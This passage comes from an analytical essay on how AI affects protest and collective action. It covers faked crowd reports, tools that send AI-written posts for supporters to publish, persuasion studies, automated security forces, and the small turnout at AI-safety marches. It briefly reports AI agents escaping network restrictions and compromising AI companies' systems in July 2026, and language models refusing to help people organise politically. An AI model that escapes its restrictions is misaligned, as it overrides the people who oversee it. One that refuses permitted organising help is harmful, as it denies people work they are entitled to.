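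(0.5 × 0.081 + 0.5 × 0.08) / (0.5 × 0.017 + 0.5 × 0.08) ≈ 1.7

A reliable report had a ratio of 4.8. With the lower ratio, belief rises only to 36%. Knowing that fakes are common is enough to make people discount true reports, even if nobody believes a particular fake.

Politicians can use that doubt against real crowds. In August 2024 Donald Trump claimed that Kamala Harris's campaign had used AI to fake a crowd at a Detroit airport rally, although thousands of people had attended and reporters had filmed them. The political scientist Jennifer Pan told Truex that people commenting on social media posts now often ask whether the content is AI. AI can also make turnout clearer, but only if people trust whoever produces the count. After the Hong Kong march of 1 July 2019, the organisers claimed 550,000 participants and the police 190,000. Researchers who used image-recognition software on video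 of the march estimated about 265,000.

Local people can check a report of a protest's turnout by going to look or by asking a friend who was there. Fabricated reports should therefore do the most damage among people far from the protest. In 1989, people outside Leipzig relied on personal contacts for news of the protests there.

Online opinion is much easier to fake than a crowd in a city centre. *Puppets or partners?* (Kunst, Bierwiaczonek and colleagues, 2026) describes software that sends political instructions to real supporters' phones, along with an AI-written post in each person's style. The supporters publish the posts from their own accounts. One such product, LogiVote, has confirmed clients in Israel, Georgia and Portugal. Readers may think that thousands of people have independently reached the same view, when they are all following one instruction. In Lohmann's terms, the posters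 are like extremists, but readers can't discount them because they look like everyone else.

Kunst and colleagues also consider a more favourable interpretation, in which ordinary people use these tools to pool their influence against elites with more resources. For a protest movement, the main benefit would be safety at the start. If 5,000 people publish their criticism in the same minute, nobody has to go first. But the organisers would hold a list of 5,000 critics, which the police would want. A government could also use the same software to have thousands of its employees praise the government in different words.

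AI companies can also withhold help from organisers. Liu and colleagues tested ten language models and found that Chinese-developed ones refused political requests more often when they concerned China than when identical requests concerned a foreign or fictional place. Refusals depended more on whether a request would help people act together than on whether it criticised the government, and the models were more likely to refuse to help organise even peaceful rallies in the government's favour. Refusals are also harder to notice than ordinary censorship, because only the user who made the request sees them. Carrozza and colleagues point out that deleting a popular post can alert people that something has happened. Determined users can often get around these limits, though, and the strictest models Liu and colleagues tested were not the hardest to circumvent.

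Restricting the press makes people's information less similar. In the model in *Similarity of Information and Collective Action* (Basak, Deb and Kuvalekar, 2024), this helps the strongest regimes, but weaker ones may face larger protests. The people in the model want a change of regime but would rather let others do the protesting. When they have similar information, each can better predict what the others will do. If only a very large crowd can topple the regime, similar information encourages protest, because people become more confident that enough others will come. If a small crowd is enough, it can discourage protest, because people expect the others to manage without them.

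Finally, AI might talk people out of opposing the government. It is persuasive when people agree to a conversation. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that AI was more persuasive than professional canvassers and world championship debaters across 18,978 conversations. Covert persuasion seems to be much weaker. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. One group had a chatbot that quietly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up, another had an ordinary chatbot, and the third had an ordinary chatbot followed by one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points for the single open conversation.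 Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that there is still no evidence of large persuasive effects outside studies.

These results concern people's own opinions. A government can prevent a revolt without changing those opinions if it convinces people that hardly anyone shares them. Beliefs about what others think may be easier to change. In the Hong Kong experiment by Cantoni and colleagues, giving students a single figure changed their predictions of turnout. Fewer people have strong feelings about how many others will attend a march than about policy. A chatbot that regularly gave users the impression that most people were satisfied, without ever arguing with them, might do more to prevent a cascade than the one Velez and colleagues tested.

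### Forces that cannot refuse orders

All the arguments so far assume that a government is in danger once everyone knows how many people oppose it. That was true in Leipzig on 9 October 1989, when the local commanders withdrew, but a different kind of security force might not have.

According to Kulveit and colleagues, human police and soldiers limit a government in two ways. They may overthrow it, or let others do so, if it does too much harm to the part of the population they come from. They can also refuse orders, individually or as a group. Automation would weaken both limits. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, makes the same argument in an essay that Truex quotes, writing that "humans often have limits in how inhumane they are willing to be". If machines did the shooting, a crowd of 300,000 could reveal the full extent of the opposition without changing anything.

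Iran shows that a government can survive the exposure of widespread opposition even without automated forces. According to Anastasopoulos and Lian, millions of people protested across all 31 provinces in January 2026. Cameras and software had failed to keep them at home, and the opposition was clearly large. The government stayed in power by using live ammunition and foreign militias, and the death toll may have exceeded 30,000. Foreign fighters offer a ruler some of the same advantages as machines because they have fewer ties to the protesters than domestic troops do. The case is evidence against the idea that AI can prevent protest by predicting it, but it supports the view that revealing opposition is not enough to bring down a government whose security forces are willing to kill.

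Complete automation of these forces is still a prediction. In China, police departments that bought facial-recognition AI later hired fewer officers, and more of the new recruits had desk jobs. Fewer officers would therefore have to face a crowd, but people still analyse the images and pass on the orders. Those people have friends and relatives, and they too can learn from an unexpectedly large protest. Kulveit and colleagues expect governments to need fewer and fewer of them, and to depend less on citizens' taxes and labour. Protesters would then have much less to withhold, even if they knew their own numbers accurately.

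## Why polls show fear of AI while protests stay small

Americans and Britons can march against AI at little personal risk, and polls suggest that most of them want it slowed down or regulated, but very few march. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, found that 73% of American adults were very concerned (38%) or somewhat concerned (35%) that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". This wording makes it easy to express concern, since people can be concerned about a possibility without thinking it likely. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports an October AP-NORC poll in which 64% said AI was developing "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow". In Britain, *UK Compass*, which draws on a survey of 2,774 adults, found overwhelming support for more active regulation.

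Fewer people want AI development to stop. When Quinnipiac offered four options on the pace of AI development, 30% chose stopping work on powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, and 47% chose slowing down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a poll from 18 September, also found that Americans want to slow development but not stop it. Most of the marches demand a pause or a freeze, so the share of the public that supports their aims is closer to 30% than to 73%. Thirty percent is still about 80 million American adults.

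Protests in San Francisco, where several leading AI companies have offices, have drawn between about two dozen and a few hundred people. Trazzi expected about 140 at a march he was organising for 21 March, and thought it would be the biggest American AI safety protest to date (*Michaël Trazzi's Quick takes*, 2026). Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* put the turnout at "between a few dozen and a couple hundred". In July, hundreds marched to the offices of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind (Hunter, *Photos*, 2026). Torrez counted about two dozen people at a rally on 17 September (*'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*, 2026).

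KQED's *'Freeze AI Now:' Bay Area Activists Rally Outside OpenAI Headquarters* (2026) reports that about two dozen people also came to OpenAI's headquarters on 20 October. The rally was part of a walkout across 50 American cities and college campuses. The same turnout at every site would have made a national total of about 1,200, but turnout in one city is weak evidence of turnout elsewhere.

London's marches have been larger, and the counts conflict:

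- **28 February:** PauseAI (2026), a group that campaigns for a halt to the development of the most advanced AI, counted more than 300 marchers. Transformer's *'Scream if you want to move slower!'* gives about 300 at the peak, and 500 over the whole day by the count of Pull the Plug, the co-organiser. A volunteer writing in Extinction Rebellion UK's *March Against the Machines* (2026) remembered "thousands".
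- **21 November:** Ciudad CCS's *Jóvenes marchan en Londres para exigir una pausa a la IA* reports about 1,000 people, while Anadolu's *Rreziku i zhdukjes njerëzore* reports hundreds.
- **5 December:** Mills (2026), in *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*, reports hundreds at a march by Extinction Rebellion and Pull the Plug.

Even the highest plausible turnout figures are tiny compared with the number of people who tell pollsters they worry about AI. The 38% of Americans who told Quinnipiac they were very concerned amount to roughly 100 million adults. If one in a thousand of them marched, the crowd would be 100,000.

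### Whether the opposition is hidden

Lohmann noted that most East Germans never heard the results of polls. But national news organisations report the polls on AI, and nobody risks anything by answering them. A march against AI therefore can't reveal much about which side people are on.

Few people seem to be hiding their hostility to AI. In April 2026 someone threw a petrol bomb at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Transformer found Instagram users cheering the attack, many under their full names. Fear of extinction may be more embarrassing to admit than dislike of AI companies. A man at the November march in London told Anadolu that he knew his worry sounded crazy and like science fiction. Such embarrassment is a real social penalty, but a minor one compared with arrest.

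People could still underestimate how many others share their fear, because they may not remember the published polls. Testing this would require asking people what share of the public they think is worried and comparing their answers with the actual share. No prominent AI poll seems to have done this, so it isn't known whether worried people feel alone in their fear.

A march can still show how strongly people feel. Suppose that a city has a million adults and everyone knows from polls that 73% of them are worried. Suppose also that one worried person in 500 will march if the worry is strong, but only one in 5,000 if it is mild, and that another 150 committed campaigners will come either way. The expected crowd is then 1,610 if the worry is strong and 296 if it is mild, so a turnout of 300 would be powerful evidence that most people don't care very much. The inference fails if most worried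 people never heard about the march. Leipzigers knew where to go every Monday, whereas AI protests have irregular dates and different sites and organisers.

Lohmann's idea of private information may fit the staff of AI companies better than the general public. Staff see the systems up close, and speaking out could damage their careers. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI*, the web page for the October walkout, collects several of their statements from September 2026. On 8 September Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". The same day Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic, accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives. A researcher at OpenAI gave a similar warning two days later, and by 14 September the chief executives of both companies had also published warnings.

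Foot (2026) reports in *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* that tens of thousands of people signed up to PauseAI UK's campaign within days. This looks more like a cascade than any of the marches do, although the walkout's organisers chose the quotations and AI experts had warned publicly of extinction since at least 2023. The public seems to have reacted to who was speaking much more than to the size of a crowd.

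### Low priority and low expectations

Many people who worry about AI worry more about other things. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) describes a survey of 1,502 registered voters for a group founded by Alex Bores, a former congressional candidate whom the AI industry had opposed. Half thought AI was moving too fast, but AI came last among 13 issues they cared about. The survey took place in September, the month of the insiders' warnings. In another 2026 survey, by David Shor, AI ranked 29th. Marginal Revolution's *Do Americans really hate AI?* quotes Andy Hall, who points out that Americans have disliked social media for ten years without taking meaningful political action. He expects a real backlash once unemployment moves by about two percentage points and people blame AI.

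Low salience explains why politicians can ignore the polls. It explains a two-dozen-person rally less convincingly, because a large march needs only a small minority who care a great deal, even if most people don't put AI first, and 38% of adults described themselves as very concerned.

People who fear AI are more likely to skip protests because they think the effort is hopeless than because they are free-riding. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver who expects AI to threaten his job, told the AP, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it". In Lohmann's ten-person revolt, people who expect failure also stay at home, and the revolt does fail. Free-riding is the standard explanation for people who care but don't act, but the kind that the Hong Kong experiment found can hardly keep people away from a rally of 24, since nobody could think that the crowd was already big enough to succeed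 without them.

Onlookers may also discount the people who do march if they take them all for extremists in Lohmann's sense. Transformer described the San Francisco crowd in March as mostly men, nearly all white and very earnest, with signs that few outsiders would understand. In *Manufactured AI Panic Hits the Streets, Complete With T-Shirts, Marching Robots*, Eastman (2026) dismissed the September protests as manufactured.

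The February march in London should have been harder to dismiss, because some of the marchers were closer to the moderates whose presence is informative. They included a musician and three picture-book authors and illustrators. Transformer's reporter asked some marchers about that week's biggest AI story, a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, and none of them had been following it.

### Tests of different messages

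Another explanation is that campaigners talk about the wrong danger. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person saw 15 random sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each set. The researchers wanted to find which messages would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative.

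Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Existential risk came last overall and was last or second to last in most groups, but it ranked fourth of six among 18-to-24-year-olds.

*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* reports further evidence from a pre-registered randomised trial that Social Change Lab, a research group that studies protest movements, ran with 3,467 British adults in March 2026. Participants read about different AI harms, and the researchers measured their "willingness to act". Human extinction scored lowest, at 14 out of 100. Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026), a consultancy's report on focus groups with liberal and conservative men and women, recommends starting with present problems such as jobs and harm to children, then moving on to AI agents escaping their test environments, and leaving the threat to humanity for later.

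None of these studies measured whether anybody went to a protest. In the American test, everyone had to pick a favourite from each set of four, so the results can show that jobs ranked above extinction but not that either would lead people to protest. In focus groups, Trippenbach and colleagues found that people cared a lot about jobs but rarely connected the threat to politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

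A message's average survey score is a poor guide to how many people will march. Suppose that a message about jobs makes everyone slightly more sympathetic, while a message about extinction leaves 999 people in 1,000 unmoved and persuades the last one to march. The jobs message would score higher in a survey, but the extinction message would produce the bigger crowd. Two London marches in late 2026 came close to testing this. PauseAI's march on 21 November was about the dangers of advanced AI, and the one on 5 December was mainly about present harms such as surveillance, misinformation and data centres. Both started near the BBC's headquarters and ended at Downing Street. The first drew about 1,000 people by two accounts and hundreds by a third, and the second drew hundreds. Present harms did not bring out a larger crowd, though fatigue may have reduced turnout at the second march, which came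 only two weeks after the first.

Fear of extinction has drawn large protests before. Irreplaceable's organisers point to 12 June 1982, when a million people gathered in New York's Central Park to demand a freeze on nuclear weapons. Trippenbach and colleagues reply that nuclear war was not abstract in the same way, because people had seen pictures of Hiroshima and many remembered the bombing of other cities. AI has no equivalent to those bombings, but the danger is less abstract than it was when they ran their test. In July 2026, AI agents got around network restrictions and compromised parts of the systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face, another AI company. The American message test and the British trial both predate that incident and the insiders' warnings in September, so their rankings may be out of date.

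### Disputes among the campaigners

These results bear on a dispute over whether people who fear extinction should march with people who have other complaints. Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, told Transformer that a popular movement might drop existential risk to please everyone, and could waste its experts' credibility. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First replied that Congress will act on AI one way or another, and that organised groups will shape what it does. John Sherman, who runs an organisation focused on AI's threat to human survival, wants campaigners to "run full speed ahead" towards parents and opponents of data centres. *Thoughts on the Pause AI protest* expresses mixed feelings about February's joint march in London. Its writer expects superintelligent AI to kill everyone but is otherwise keen on AI, and finds some of the other complaints, such as water use,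 "dumb".

Lohmann's theory suggests that a varied crowd is harder for onlookers to dismiss as a handful of zealots, but is weaker evidence about any one demand. Maxime Fournes, PauseAI's chief executive, made much the same case for variety in London when he told the marchers that people should listen when so many different groups agree. But if 500 people march about jobs, copyright, water and extinction, a politician can't tell how many would be satisfied by a law on data centres. The form in Pull the Plug's *Sign Up to March Against The Machines* let people choose a climate, trade union or student bloc, among others. These blocs could help, because onlookers can count each group separately.

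Campaigners also disagree about whether small protests are worth holding. PauseAI UK's first protest, in 2023, drew two people. In *One year of PauseAI UK*, the group says that attendance has since doubled about every seven months. One commenter objected that half of February's marchers had come with Pull the Plug. The commenter counted only those who wanted a pause and got roughly 20, 20, 40 and 150 people at four protests, which is not obviously a steady doubling.

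The November march partly supports PauseAI UK's claim. Doubling every seven months would turn 300 marchers in February into about 700 by 21 November, which fits a count of "hundreds" but is below 1,000. If the commenter is right that only 150 people came to support a pause in February, and 1,000 did in November, attendance doubled about every three months. But with so few protests and such rough counts, almost any growth rate would fit.

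PauseAI UK explains the growth differently from Lohmann. It assumes that each person needs a certain amount of evidence before worrying about superhuman AI, and that these amounts follow a bell curve. As AI improves, more people see enough evidence to worry. On this theory the evidence comes from AI itself, so one protest need not lead to a larger one. Small protests are still useful because they keep an organisation ready for a sudden shock, like the one in September. Even so, at most about one in twenty of the tens of thousands who signed up then marched in November.

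The opposing view is that small protests do harm. *March to Stop Superintelligence*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, warns that marches "can send the wrong message if they're small". Both views could be right, but for different audiences. Someone who remembers the two-person protest of 2023 would see 300 marchers as a surprising success, while a Londoner who has seen huge marches for other causes would take the same turnout as a sign that hardly anybody cares.

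### Pledges to march if others do

To avoid a small march, the book's website lets people pledge to march in Washington DC only if 100,000 people make the pledge. *Conditional Kickstarter for the "Don't Build It" March*, by the page's designer, argues that such a crowd would show that worrying about extinction is not a fringe concern, and that anyone who speaks up is not "a lonely dissident". Lohmann gives much the same reason for marching, but with a formal theory.

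Lohmann's ten-person revolt can show which part of the participation problem a pledge solves. Suppose that each person can make a binding promise to march if at least three people promise in total. For someone whose cost is exactly at the cutpoint C, there are three cases:

- If fewer than two of the other nine promise, nobody marches and the promise costs nothing.
- If exactly two promise, this person's promise makes the revolt succeed, for a net gain of 1 − C.
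- If three or more promise, the revolt would have succeeded anyway, and the promise costs C.

As before, the expected gain and the expected cost must balance at the cutpoint:

P(exactly 2) × (1 − C) = P(3 or more) × C

The only positive solution is a cutpoint of about 0.311, at which the revolt succeeds about 65% of the time. The old low cutpoint, at which the revolt almost always failed, disappears because people lose nothing by promising when too few others do. It is still possible that nobody promises, but expecting few others to promise is no longer a reason to hold back.

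Compared with the old high cutpoint, the chance of success rises only from 57% to 65%, because pledges don't stop people from free-riding in the hope that enough others will promise without them. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose researchers wrote the book, tells potential marchers that 100,000 others must also pledge, "so you can be sure your presence will count". This assures pledgers that they won't be standing in an embarrassingly small crowd, but in one sense no single pledger's presence will count, because with 100,000 others committed, the march will do just as well without any one of them.

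The real pledge isn't binding either. Once the target is reached, everyone still has to decide whether to travel to Washington, and by then they will expect a very large crowd. PauseAI UK's experience suggests that many would stay home, although its supporters had only joined a campaign, not promised to march.

The wording may also lose the organisers some support. One person who commented on *Conditional Kickstarter for the "Don't Build It" March* had pledged despite disagreeing with the book, and suspected that its stark claims would put off others who also oppose building superintelligence. A public count of pledges could show those people how many others agree with them long before anyone marches. It would be weaker evidence than a crowd of the same size, because pledging takes almost no effort.
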